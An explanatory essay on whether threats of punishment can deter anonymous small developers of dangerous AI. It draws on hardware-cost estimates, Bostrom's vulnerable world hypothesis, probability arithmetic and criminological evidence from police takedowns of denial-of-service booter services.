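# Deterrence and attribution against anonymous small developers of dangerous AI

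## The problem of threatening developers whom nobody can see

Deterrence means trying to stop people from doing something by making them expect to be worse off if they do it. Police and courts use it against would-be criminals, and nuclear-armed states use it against each other. In both cases, whoever makes the threat knows roughly whom they are threatening, or expects to find out afterwards. Some researchers on AI risk foresee a kind of developer whom nobody could identify even roughly beforehand or expect to identify afterwards.

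Suppose three friends train a capable AI in a spare room, on graphics cards they own. They have no licence, no investors and no company name. They put a copy online and go back to their jobs. Seven months later, software running on hacked machines in a dozen countries shuts down the payment systems of several banks. Investigators slowly work out that an AI did it and that no known laboratory made it. To deter the three friends, a threat would have had to reach them before they began, when no official had heard of them and they had good reason to think they would never be caught.

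### How little hardware it might take

General AI is AI that can learn and carry out almost any intellectual task a person can, without human help. If a small group could one day train it in secret on ordinary hardware, governments could not list everyone developing it. The case depends on this possibility, which most people in the field do not expect.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, put 75 percent on one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card being enough to run an AI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. His estimate assumes that people have already spent a few years making the method efficient. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) takes the human brain as an upper limit on the computation that an equally able machine needs. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections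 between its nerve cells, and each one passes a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. So at most about 10^14 signals cross synapses every second. Byrnes allowed one arithmetic operation per signal, and the RTX 4090 performs close to that many, 8.3 × 10^13 per second.

Holden Karnofsky, extrapolating from today's language models (the kind behind ChatGPT), suggested that training an AI might take several hundred million times as much computation as running it for a year. For a person the ratio is about 20, because raising an engineer takes some twenty years of brain activity, and Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to have a similar ratio. If so, anyone who could run such an AI could also train it, on what he calls "abundant and untraceable hardware". By 2025 he was guessing that something like one consumer graphics card would be enough to train it from scratch. He added that,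 once the method was known, tens of thousands of actors all over the world could probably train superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything).

Byrnes presents these as guesses, and he estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance expect superintelligence to come from language models instead. Much of the technical dispute is about memory. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and computing, argues that training would take about 1,000 graphics cards, because one card has too little memory. A reply to Byrnes's 2025 argument gives a higher figure. It counts 100 trillion connections in the brain at one byte each, for a total of 100 terabytes, or about four thousand times the memory of an RTX 4090. Byrnes thinks the brain stores far less than its synapses would allow. He first put the amount at 10 gigabytes or less, then raised the limit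 to 100 after a reader reminded him of people who have memorised thousands of books. The new limit is more than the card's 24 gigabytes, but he kept his headline probabilities. Other critics grant that a far more efficient method may exist but see no reason to expect it within ten years, since neuroscientists have looked for the brain's learning algorithm for decades without finding it.

Nobody can yet measure how much hardware a dangerous AI would need, because nobody has built one. But the sceptical estimates have quite different implications. A thousand gaming cards cost about $1.6 million at list price, which a rich cult or a successful criminal gang could afford, and would draw about 450 kilowatts, which a power company might notice. A developer at that scale would still be small, but somewhat easier to detect.

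Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, estimates that xAI spent about $490 million to train Grok 4, released in 2025. The run took about 246 million hours of work by H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on vague public statements by xAI. The run used about 5 × 10^26 operations, the most of any Epoch knows of, and the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. By contrast, Byrnes pictures researchers using ten or so H100s for a couple of weeks. That is 3,360 chip-hours, or about $7,000 at the rental price in Epoch's Grok estimate. Ten chips would also be hard to find among all those in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s.

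If general AI arrives only through projects the size of Grok 4, governments can name nearly everyone able to build it. But small developers would still matter because they can start from somebody else's model. A small developer here means a person or small group that can train or adapt a dangerous AI without a large data centre, a licence or a public name. They can already adapt open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them on their own hardware. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

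The lag is longer in hacking, at 6 to 7 months, according to an October 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The same month, Epoch's researchers reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's makers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users.

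The largest open-weight models do not fit on a gaming PC, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year. Developers who follow the frontier and train their own models also save money, because they can skip the experiments that failed. Epoch AI estimates in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that only about 10 percent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs.

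Byrnes expects the trained parameters of even private models to reach the dark web sooner or later, and altering a stolen model takes far less computing power than training a new one. He therefore doubts that his own estimate of training costs matters much for governance. The prospect of stolen models seems the stronger reason to take small developers seriously, because it does not depend on anyone discovering a new method. But developers who start from a stolen model are limited to the abilities it can support.

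### What a threat has to outweigh

Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an act by threatening to penalize whoever does it. Deterrence by denial means discouraging an act by making it unlikely to succeed. A bank that patches its software quickly practises denial against the three friends without knowing that they exist. Punishment, by contrast, depends on attribution, which means establishing who is responsible for an act well enough to justify a response.

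The basic condition for punishment to work is short. A person who weighs costs is considering an act that brings a gain G. With probability p, someone identifies and punishes them, at a cost to them of S. On average the act is worth G − p × S, and refraining is worth zero. So the person refrains when

p × S > G.

The left-hand side is the expected penalty, which is the probability of punishment, p, multiplied by the severity of the punishment. Suppose the gain is worth $1 million and the punishment is as bad for the offender as losing $10 million. Then p must exceed 10 percent to deter the act. If the authorities also confiscate the gain whenever they catch someone, the threshold falls only slightly, to about 9 percent. Denial lowers the right-hand side, the expected gain. If good defences give the act only an even chance of succeeding, the expected gain falls to $500,000 and the threshold,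 without confiscation, falls to 5 percent.

Now let p be 1 percent. To deter the same person from seeking the same $1 million, S would have to exceed $100 million, which is more than most individuals can lose. Prison raises S well above a person's savings, because most people would give up a great deal to stay free, but a person has a limited number of years to lose. S therefore has a ceiling for every individual. Once punishment reaches it, harsher laws add nothing, and a government that wants a stronger threat has to raise p.

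Raising p is hard because four steps must all succeed. Someone must recognise that an AI caused the harm. Investigators must trace the AI to a machine, connect the machine to a person, and bring that person before a court with the power to punish. If each step has a 50 percent chance of success, p is one in sixteen, or about 6 percent, and the $10 million punishment in the example no longer deters. Deterrence also depends on the developer's own estimate of p beforehand, and the three friends may never have heard of anyone going to prison for training an AI.

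The inequality leaves out the damage to everyone else. A developer who stands to gain $1 million makes the same calculation whether the likely result is a ruined company or a ruined country, unless the penalty rises with the damage, and S soon reaches its ceiling. The inequality also covers only one developer's decision. It doesn't determine how many others would have to refrain as well, which matters a great deal if there are tens of thousands of them.

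### Four kinds of developer, three acts to punish

G and S are subjective, and small developers differ enormously in what they want. Four kinds of developer are worth distinguishing, one of which is the omnicidal actor, a person or group that wants to kill all or nearly all of humanity.

| Kind of developer | What the gain (G) is | Where the threat is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking criminal | Money, from theft, fraud or extortion | p may be too small |
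| Omnicidal actor | The deaths themselves | S may count for nothing with someone who expects to die |
| Careless experimenter | Curiosity, reputation, perhaps a product | Expects no harm, and so no punishment for harm |
| Believer in a mission | A great good, such as curing disease or forestalling a worse AI | G may be larger than any S |

The inequality is easy to apply only to the criminal, because both sides can be measured in money. It also applies to the believer, but it shows that the threat of punishment may not deter them. Somebody who thinks their AI will save a million lives may decide that twenty years in prison is worth it, and may also expect to be thanked rather than put on trial. People can also move from one row to another. For example, an experimenter who finds that the AI can break into bank accounts may become a criminal within an afternoon.

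A government also has to choose which act to punish. The three friends built the AI, released it, and caused harm with it, and a law could penalize any of these acts. Building, which includes training a model or adapting one, happens before anyone is hurt, so investigators have no damage to trace back and would have to notice quiet activity in a private house. Punishing it also requires a law that forbids it. Releasing, which means publishing the model or letting it act on outside systems, tends to leave evidence such as an account or an upload. Harm attracts by far the most investigators, but they start late, in this case seven months after the friends went back to work.

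The choice between punishing harm and punishing unlicensed release matters most for the careless experimenter. Suppose an experimenter puts the chance of serious harm at one in a thousand and values the project at $20,000. Even if causing harm carries a $10 million penalty and the police are certain to catch anyone who does it, the experimenter faces an expected penalty of only $10,000 and goes ahead. A $200,000 fine for unlicensed release, with a one-in-five chance of getting caught, brings the expected penalty to $40,000 and stops the project. The fine works better despite being fifty times smaller, because the experimenter knows they are about to release something but doesn't believe they are about to hurt anyone.

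A law against building dangerous AI can stop an omnicidal actor whether or not the threat of prison deters them, because it lets the police arrest them before they attack. This is closer to denial than to punishment. Punishment after the attack would be of little use, because an attack that came close to killing everyone might leave no court to hold a trial.

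## The view that threats fail when one undeterred person is enough

A large enough expected penalty can deter one developer, but some researchers think the number of developers is the harder problem. If a single person with a dangerous AI could devastate the world, they argue, threats would have to deter everyone able to build one, year after year. Some of those people would go ahead even if they were certain to go to prison, so threats would eventually fail, however well they worked on everyone else.

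The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He wrote about technology in general, and his main example is a bomb. When he mentions AI as a danger, he mainly means that states and leading developers might launch unsafe systems to stay ahead of their rivals. His argument applies to small developers only if general AI becomes cheap enough for them to build, as Byrnes expects, or if they can do comparable damage with a model they have copied or stolen.

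### Easy nukes

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In his story the physicist Leo Szilard discovers this in the 1930s and realises that he has to keep it secret. But he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, students wonder what the danger is, and some of them work it out. After the first few cities have been destroyed, governments confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing the materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, although attackers still destroy many cities in it.

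He thinks even the threat of execution won't deter everyone. In terms of the inequality p × S > G, the governments in the story have raised S to its maximum with executions and used informants and raids to raise p, but they still lose cities. Some of the bombers are extortionists, who might have stopped if capture had been likely enough. Others are nihilists or people who just want to see what would happen.

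Bostrom traces the danger to the "semi-anarchic default condition", his name for three features of the present world. States can't watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people have very different motives. Many want money, status or comfort, but a few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, "would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves".

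Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world moves far enough away from this condition. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

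He infers that the residual exists from the size and variety of the human population. Any random person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, perhaps out of hatred, revenge or delusion, and among billions of people somebody will. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be impossible to deter, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He doesn't measure this, and his closest present-day evidence is malicious hackers, some of whom have shut down city services for ransom. He accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon.

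Bostrom thinks it makes good sense to deter the people who can be deterred. But for a sufficiently destructive technology, he writes, the remaining group of people who can't be deterred "renders deterrence inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught".

The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization depends on the weapon. If each bomb ruins one city, it takes hundreds of bombers, although they don't need to know about each other. Bostrom contrasts this with a disease that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions after a single release. One such group would be enough, and he expects civilization would probably last only a few years. If their AI could do damage on that scale, the three friends with their graphics cards are more like this group than like the lone bomber.

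Some researchers who put deterrence at the centre of AI policy also leave small groups out of it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend a scheme that Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, had published earlier that year with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into an insurmountable advantage. A state can make that threat only if it knows the project exists and who runs it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that nonstate actors cannot be robustly deterred, and propose instead to keep AI that could serve as a weapon out of their hands.

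### Why halving the residual would not halve the risk

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who has written a reply to Bostrom, proposes deradicalizing people to reduce the small number whom threats don't deter. But Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe argue in *How vulnerable is the world?* that halving that number would not halve the risk, because in many cases any one of the remaining people could devastate civilization alone.

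In his earlier paper, Bostrom estimated that halving the residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. He reasoned that nobody knows how destructive the technology will be. If an invention lets an ordinary person kill a million people, it might about as easily let them kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization might therefore be one or thousands, and he treats each power of ten in between as about equally likely.

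An example with made-up numbers gives a similar figure. Suppose the number of attackers needed is between 1 and 10,000, is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold ranges, and everyone in the residual who can attack does so. Then 1,000 attackers would be enough in three of the four ranges, so the chance of devastation would be 75 percent. Halving their number to 500 would lower the chance to about 67 percent, a drop of only about a tenth.

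But this holds only if the residual is large. With ten capable attackers, the chance in the same example is 25 percent, and halving their number reduces it to about 17 percent, a cut of nearly a third. Deradicalization would therefore do more good while few people can build a dangerous AI than after the ability has spread.

### The arithmetic of many actors

The person who goes ahead may mean no harm. Bostrom points out that when people can each take a step independently, the chance that someone takes it approaches certainty as their number grows. He and his colleagues call one form of this the unilateralist's curse. It affects people who share the same goals but judge the evidence differently, because the one who most underestimates the danger decides the outcome for everyone. If 100 careful groups could each release a dangerous AI, and each independently had a 99 percent chance of deciding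 against it, the chance that at least one would release it is 63 percent.

A short formula covers the general case. Suppose many people could each cause a catastrophe, with a tiny chance that any one of them does so in a given year, and let r be the expected number of catastrophes per year. The chance of at least one is then

1 − e^(−r),

where e is about 2.718. The formula comes from multiplying together each person's chance of not causing a catastrophe. If 100,000 people each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing one, r is 2. The chance that none of them does is e^(−2), or about 14 percent, which leaves an 86 percent chance of at least one.

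Now suppose that threats could deter some of these people but not others, and that those who could be deterred account for 1.9 of the 2 expected catastrophes, while the rest account for 0.1. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Case | Expected catastrophes a year (r) | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deterrence | 2 | 86% | Over 99.9% |
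| Threats stop nine in ten deterrable people | 0.29 | 25% | Over 99.9% |
| Threats stop every deterrable person | 0.1 | 9.5% | 95% |
| The same, with half as many undeterrable people | 0.05 | 4.9% | 78% |

In the third row, threats deter everyone who can be deterred and prevent 95 percent of the catastrophes. Even so, the chance of at least one catastrophe in thirty years is 95 percent. This is the strongest numerical argument for the view that threats fail. But in the same row, threats also raise the average wait for the first catastrophe from six months to ten years, and a government could do a lot in that time.

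These results assume that people act independently, that the rates stay constant, that one success is enough, and that nobody can defend against an attack. Each of these assumptions could easily be wrong.

If attacks are independent, an average of 0.1 a year gives a 95 percent chance of at least one in thirty years. But attacks may come in bunches, for example because ten people copy the same leaked model. If ten attacks came together about once a century, the average would be the same, but the thirty-year chance would fall to 26 percent. Uncertainty about the technology has a similar effect, because it applies to everyone at once. Suppose there is an even chance that small developers will never be able to build such an AI, and that if they can, the undeterrable ones will cause 0.2 catastrophes a year. The average is again 0.1, but the thirty-year chance is about 50 percent. Most people in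 the field don't expect general AI to run on home hardware, so some reduction of this kind seems right.

The yearly rate may not stay constant. If it starts at 0.1 and halves every five years, perhaps because defences improve, the chance of catastrophe within thirty years is 51 percent and hardly rises afterwards. If the rate doubles every five years, because hardware gets cheaper and the methods spread, the chance reaches 95 percent within twelve years. Bostrom expects some periods of vulnerability to end once protective technology becomes affordable. Deterrence looks much better if the period is short. Over five years, perfect deterrence of the first group reduces the chance of catastrophe from almost 100 percent to 39 percent.

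Changing the assumption that one success is enough makes the biggest difference. If civilization could survive nine catastrophes but not a tenth, threats would almost certainly save it, although the catastrophes that still happened would be terrible. If threats stopped everyone who can be deterred, the expected number of catastrophes over thirty years would be three, and the chance of ten or more would be about 0.1 percent. Without deterrence, ten would be expected within the first five years.

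The easy nukes story is a weaker argument against deterrence than the engineered disease, because each bomb destroys only one city. If threats stopped most of the bombers, civilization might survive the rest. Bostrom could reply that ending civilization would take only hundreds of bombers, and the world has thousands of people whom threats would not deter. That reply depends on there being many such people, but the argument from the disease works even if there are very few.

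Unlike punishment, denial works on people who don't care what happens to them. If defences stop nine in ten attacks by undeterrable people, the expected number of successful attacks falls to 0.01 a year, and the chance of at least one in thirty years falls to 26 percent. If they stop 99 in 100, that chance is 3 percent. To get it below 1 percent, defences could let through no more than about one attack in 300. Banks and software companies might struggle to achieve that even against ordinary hackers, and the attackers here would have a capable AI.

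Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argued that even powerful, well-behaved AIs would in many scenarios fail to protect the world from bad ones. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is another name for general AI.) Attack may be easier than defence, and people may not trust the good AIs enough to let them do what is needed. He thought better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society were unlikely to solve these problems. He thought only a few measures might work, such as preventing everyone from creating AGI, by force if necessary, and he doubted that anyone would carry them out.

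If these doubts about defence are right and one success would be enough, threats can only delay a catastrophe. If either assumption is wrong, threats could do far more. Nobody yet knows whether both hold for AI, because that depends on what a small developer's system could do against the defences in place at the time.

### Is technology really moving this way?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether small groups are becoming more dangerous. He noted that many people in the technology world were warning that individuals could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs, planes or computer hacking, but said he knew of no figures over time that showed any of these dangers growing.

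He later added two comments that supported his view. The writer Kevin Kelly had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies large-scale risks, had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do.

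This is good evidence against a steady rise in what individuals can do, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on one. He compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn, where a single black ball would be enough to destroy the civilization that drew it. A chart of past damage would look flat until someone pulled out a black ball. Still, people have invented a great many things without giving individuals the power to destroy civilization, which is some reason to think black balls are rare.

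Sandberg's point about support teams may also apply less to AI. A general AI could do much of the planning and technical work that an attacker would otherwise have to recruit people for, though not necessarily the physical work. An attacker can also avoid the cost of development by stealing a trained model. One reader made this point in a reply to Hanson, comparing it to stealing a nuclear weapon without paying what it cost to build.

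The $1,000 Firefox attacks that Epoch AI reported are some evidence that hacking, at least, can be cheap. But Hanson asked for a trend in the harm that small groups do, and the price of an attack on a browser does not show such a trend.

Hanson also objected to reasoning from extreme cases. Lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law", and he worried that basing policy on unlikely disasters would similarly produce bad policy. For every extreme scenario that would justify more government, there may be another that would justify less, and they are very hard to compare. Bostrom had written almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger government, saying they were already well known. Hanson thought that someone looking for new benefits should look for new drawbacks too.

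Bostrom accepts that surveillance could help despots and that a world government could fall into bad hands, and he takes no position on whether the benefits outweigh these risks. Hanson's objection is therefore a good reason to hesitate over the remedies, but it doesn't show that threats can stop people who would ignore them.

### How many undeterrable people could do it?

Another objection is that nobody should base policy on the people threats don't deter before finding out how many there are and how competent they are. Bostrom's figure of one person in a million is a guess. It also covers everyone, when only people who could build or adapt a dangerous AI are relevant.

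Byrnes guessed that tens of thousands of actors might eventually be able to train superintelligence. Suppose there are 50,000, each a single person, and one in a million people is undeterrable. The expected number of undeterrable people among them is 0.05, so there is a 95 percent chance that there are none. If ten million people had the ability, the expected number would be ten. The spread of the ability would then matter more than any plausible change in the law.

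The calculation may be too reassuring, because capable developers are not a random sample of humanity. People who badly want to destroy the world have more reason than most to learn how. Bostrom mentions that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. But such weapons are hard to obtain, and people who are prepared to kill everyone may be worse than average at running a difficult technical project. AI could help them if it supplied the skill they lack. The undeterrable group is also larger if it includes believers in a mission, and one in a million may be far too low an estimate of how common they are.

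If better estimates showed that few people are capable, a government could concentrate on that group. Bostrom grants that a new technology may at first be usable only by specialists, and screening the staff of a few laboratories could then reduce the risk for several years. But screening works less well against developers who need no laboratory or employer. Ćirković also wants researchers to map future technologies so that they know in advance which ones would be dangerous.

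Bostrom's main reason for not waiting is that the warning might be very short. A laboratory could publish a result, a blogger could explain how to use it for mass destruction, and governments would have days or even hours to respond. A surveillance system that could catch everyone who tried would take many years to build. He suggests that a state might build one in advance and leave it mostly unused, but admits that this would create a tool for a future dictator. The danger of a late response seems a good reason to study developers who can't be deterred and prepare some defences now, but it is a much weaker reason to monitor whole populations before anyone knows whether the number of such developers is closer to zero or to ten thousand.

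People who hold this view would rely mainly on measures that work even when threats don't deter the developer. Bostrom's argument points to preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to stop them before they act. He calculated that monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 percent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would restrict access to the dangerous technology. Byrnes considered using friendly AIs to stop the bad ones, but someone would first have to work out how to make a powerful AI reliably friendly.

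## The view that likely punishment stops most offenders

Bostrom accepts that threats deter many people, but he builds his argument on the few they don't deter. Economists and criminologists usually expect most would-be offenders to respond to the chance of getting caught, so a government that raises this chance should reduce crime, though never eliminate it. If small developers of dangerous AI behave like other offenders, far fewer of them would go ahead when punishment is likely.

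### Why the chance of getting caught matters most

The economist Gary Becker gave this view its modern form in *Crime and punishment* (1968), which treated law enforcement as a set of choices the public makes. The public decides how much to spend on police and courts, which affects how likely they are to discover an offence and convict the offender. It also chooses how heavy the punishment is and what form it takes, such as a fine or prison. In the inequality p × S > G, spending affects p and the other choices determine S.

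Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that for Becker there is an optimal amount of crime, the amount that minimizes society's total loss from crime and from fighting it. For shoplifting, that amount is well above zero, because a guard in every aisle would cost more than the stolen goods. But if a single offence could cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, cutting the yearly chance of it by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $100 billion a year. Becker's approach can therefore justify enormous spending against dangerous AI, but only on measures that lower the chance of such an offence.

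In the inequality, doubling either p or S doubles the expected penalty, but real offenders seem to care more about p. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary for policymakers of a 2013 essay in which the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". In a later chapter, *Deterrence*, Nagin stresses that the certainty of apprehension deters people, rather than the severity of what follows.

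Durlauf and Nagin argued from similar evidence that governments could probably reduce crime without spending more by moving money from prisons to policing. Studies consistently find less crime where there are more police, presumably because offenders expect to get caught, while long mandatory sentences are hard to justify as deterrents. Durlauf and Nagin called these conclusions tentative.

One possible reason long sentences add so little is that people care less about distant years. Suppose someone counts each year in prison as 80 percent as bad as the year before. A ten-year sentence then feels like about 4.5 years, and a twenty-year sentence like 4.9. Doubling the sentence increases the expected penalty by about 11 percent, whereas doubling the chance of punishment doubles it.

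Deterrence depends on how likely offenders think punishment is. Tyler (2025) reviewed research on perceived risk and found that people's estimates of the risk often, though not always, affect how frequently they break rules. He ranked the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. In a 2013 essay quoted by the blog Exploring the Problem Space (2022), Nagin wrote that beginners and people who have never offended think capture is more likely than experienced offenders do. People who have escaped capture before worry about it less.

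This could help at first with AI, because nearly every small developer would be a beginner. But the effect may wear off quickly. An experimenter might start out as worried as if they had seen police catch one developer in ten. After they release ten models without being caught, the count is one in twenty, and their estimate of the risk falls from 10 percent to 5. In the earlier example of a $1 million gain, the chance had to exceed 10 percent to deter. The experimenter's estimate is now half that, even though the police may be just as good at catching developers as before.

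### Attacks for twenty dollars a month

Street policing does little to deter a few friends training an AI at home, so the market for denial-of-service attacks is a closer comparison. These attacks flood a computer with so much traffic that it drops off the internet. Websites known as booters sell them for about $10 to $20 a month, and customers need hardly any skill. Many victims are people playing online games. Like a developer who adapts an open-weight model, a booter's customer works from home with a cheap, harmful tool that somebody else built.

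Booter operators interviewed in 2014 weren't worried about the police. Arrests and prosecutions followed in several countries, and in *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured what happened to the number of attacks. They relied mainly on a network of decoy machines posing as the badly configured servers that attackers bounce traffic off, and also collected the running totals that booters advertise on their own websites. They estimated how many attacks to expect each week between June 2016 and April 2019, given the market's growth and seasonal variation, and looked for periods when the actual number fell well below this.

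They found five such periods, each of which followed a widely reported event.

| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A court sentences a man over the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, amid other police actions (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
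| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

The longest effect lasted 13 weeks and followed a phone call between an FBI agent and the owner of the forum, who then closed the section where booters advertised. Police action may explain part of this effect. In December 2016, during those 13 weeks, police in several countries arrested 34 people and cautioned 101 suspects in an operation against booter customers.

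The sentences fit Nagin's point about severity. In April 2017 a British court gave a 19-year-old 24 months, later reduced to 21, for running a booter that customers had used for a reported 1.7 million attacks. Attacks did not fall significantly afterward. They fell 24 percent after the British vDOS sentence, which was shorter and suspended. Collier and his co-authors concluded that publicity about court cases had no consistent effect.

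Their method can't prove that the police caused any of the falls in attacks, because the researchers searched for falls first and then matched them to events. Differences between countries make the link more believable. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell by 24 percent in the United States and 29 percent in Germany, but not significantly in Russia. The researchers note that Russia takes a different approach to extradition. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, attacks more than doubled for four weeks, probably in revenge.

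From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency also tried a much cheaper measure, buying Google adverts that warned people in the UK searching for booters that the attacks were illegal. The number of attacks on UK addresses stopped growing, while the upward trend in the United States became about 28 percent steeper. Growth in the UK resumed a few months after the campaign ended. The comparison assumes that attackers mostly target people in their own country, which seems plausible for gamers but is hard to check.

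Newcomers to booting tended to believe that it did little harm and was effectively legal. Collier and colleagues think the adverts corrected that belief rather than changing anyone's calculation of risk. This is encouraging for deterring careless experimenters with AI, some of whom would presumably stop if they learned that releasing a dangerous model was a crime. But that requires a law against it, and the approach is less promising for people who already know they are breaking the law.

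Some of the trade moved elsewhere. Users of the closed forum section set up a new forum, which attracted almost 800 members before it shut in 2018. The FBI's operation closed two of the three biggest booters, and the third ended up with about 60 percent of the market. Smaller sites sometimes couldn't handle the rush of new customers, so for a while many people had no good alternative. Growth returned in March 2019, when one of the closed booters reopened under a similar name. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined the same operation using traffic from internet providers and a major exchange point, and also found only a temporary reduction.

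Ten weeks at 32 percent below the expected level amounts to about 6 percent fewer attacks over a year. That is a respectable result for one operation, but to sustain the reduction, a government would have had to repeat the operation about five times a year, with the same effect each time.

### The second round of seizures

The police repeated it on a larger scale. In December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those operating, and American and British police arrested seven people. A second wave in May 2023 targeted 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) followed both waves using four separate sets of attack records. The police redirected visitors from the seized sites to a page the researchers ran, so the researchers could see who was still trying to get in.

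The first wave put 23 of the 48 booters out of business. The other 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, but attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old sites. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent but recovered within about six weeks. The police may not have caused all of that drop, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. After the second wave, all 11 booters returned, typically within two days, and attacks didn't measurably fall.

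Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the people least attached to the business. If so, the second wave achieved little because the operators who were easy to discourage had already left. Visits after the first wave also seemed to come from a smaller, more committed group. Similarly, a first wave of arrests might persuade many careless AI experimenters to stop, and officials could easily mistake that for progress against the other developers.

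Fear did spread a little. Before the first wave, the National Crime Agency had set up fake booters that told anyone who registered that they had reached the police. These received only about 7,000 visits in two months, but their main purpose was to make people distrust the real ones. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, points out that customers who suspect the next site belongs to the police have a good reason to stay away. A small number of posts on the largest hacking forum began to mention fear of arrest, whereas five years earlier people there had mostly mocked the British police as incapable.

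Richer criminals have proved resilient too. LockBit, a gang that locked companies' files and demanded payment, resurfaced a week after an international police operation against it in 2024. However, a group can return without fully recovering, as the booters that came back with fewer visitors did. In online drug markets, a crackdown called Operation Onymous reduced the number of active dealers for around two months and then had no visible effect, according to research that Collier and his co-authors cite. Another study they cite found that sales in these markets seemed to rise after a court imposed a much-publicised sentence. Collier (2021) attributed the weak effect of arresting and sentencing key figures in the booter market to the difficulty of enforcing the law across borders.

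These results don't test what would happen if punishment were likely. Police mostly left booter customers alone because they believed many were minors, so a customer's chance of punishment stayed very low. Someone who shares Nagin's view could reasonably say that the effect of such a weak threat should fade within weeks, and that a 30 percent chance of arrest would deter far better.

Booter customers may also be unusually easy to frighten. Only about 2 percent of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies (services that conceal a visitor's address), and none came through the anonymity network Tor. By comparison, customers of one service for disguising Bitcoin payments hid their location in more than 60 percent of transactions. A small developer who can train a capable AI presumably knows how to hide at least as well as those Bitcoin users, so police would find it harder to make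 arrest likely.

### A warning on the screen

Closing a booter frightens its customers but also removes the service they wanted to buy, so the fall in attacks can't be attributed to fear alone. Maimon, Sobesto and Cukier (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, tested a threat on its own. They connected decoy computers to the internet and showed intruders on some of them, but not others, a banner warning of the possible consequences. The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 break-ins, and the second used 502 and recorded 3,768.

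The banner shortened intruders' visits, but it didn't make them leave at once or come back less often. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, meaning that offenders continue but do less or act more carefully. During repeated visits, the effect was weaker on machines with fast connections, which are more useful to an attacker. In terms of the inequality, a larger G seems to have outweighed the same threat.

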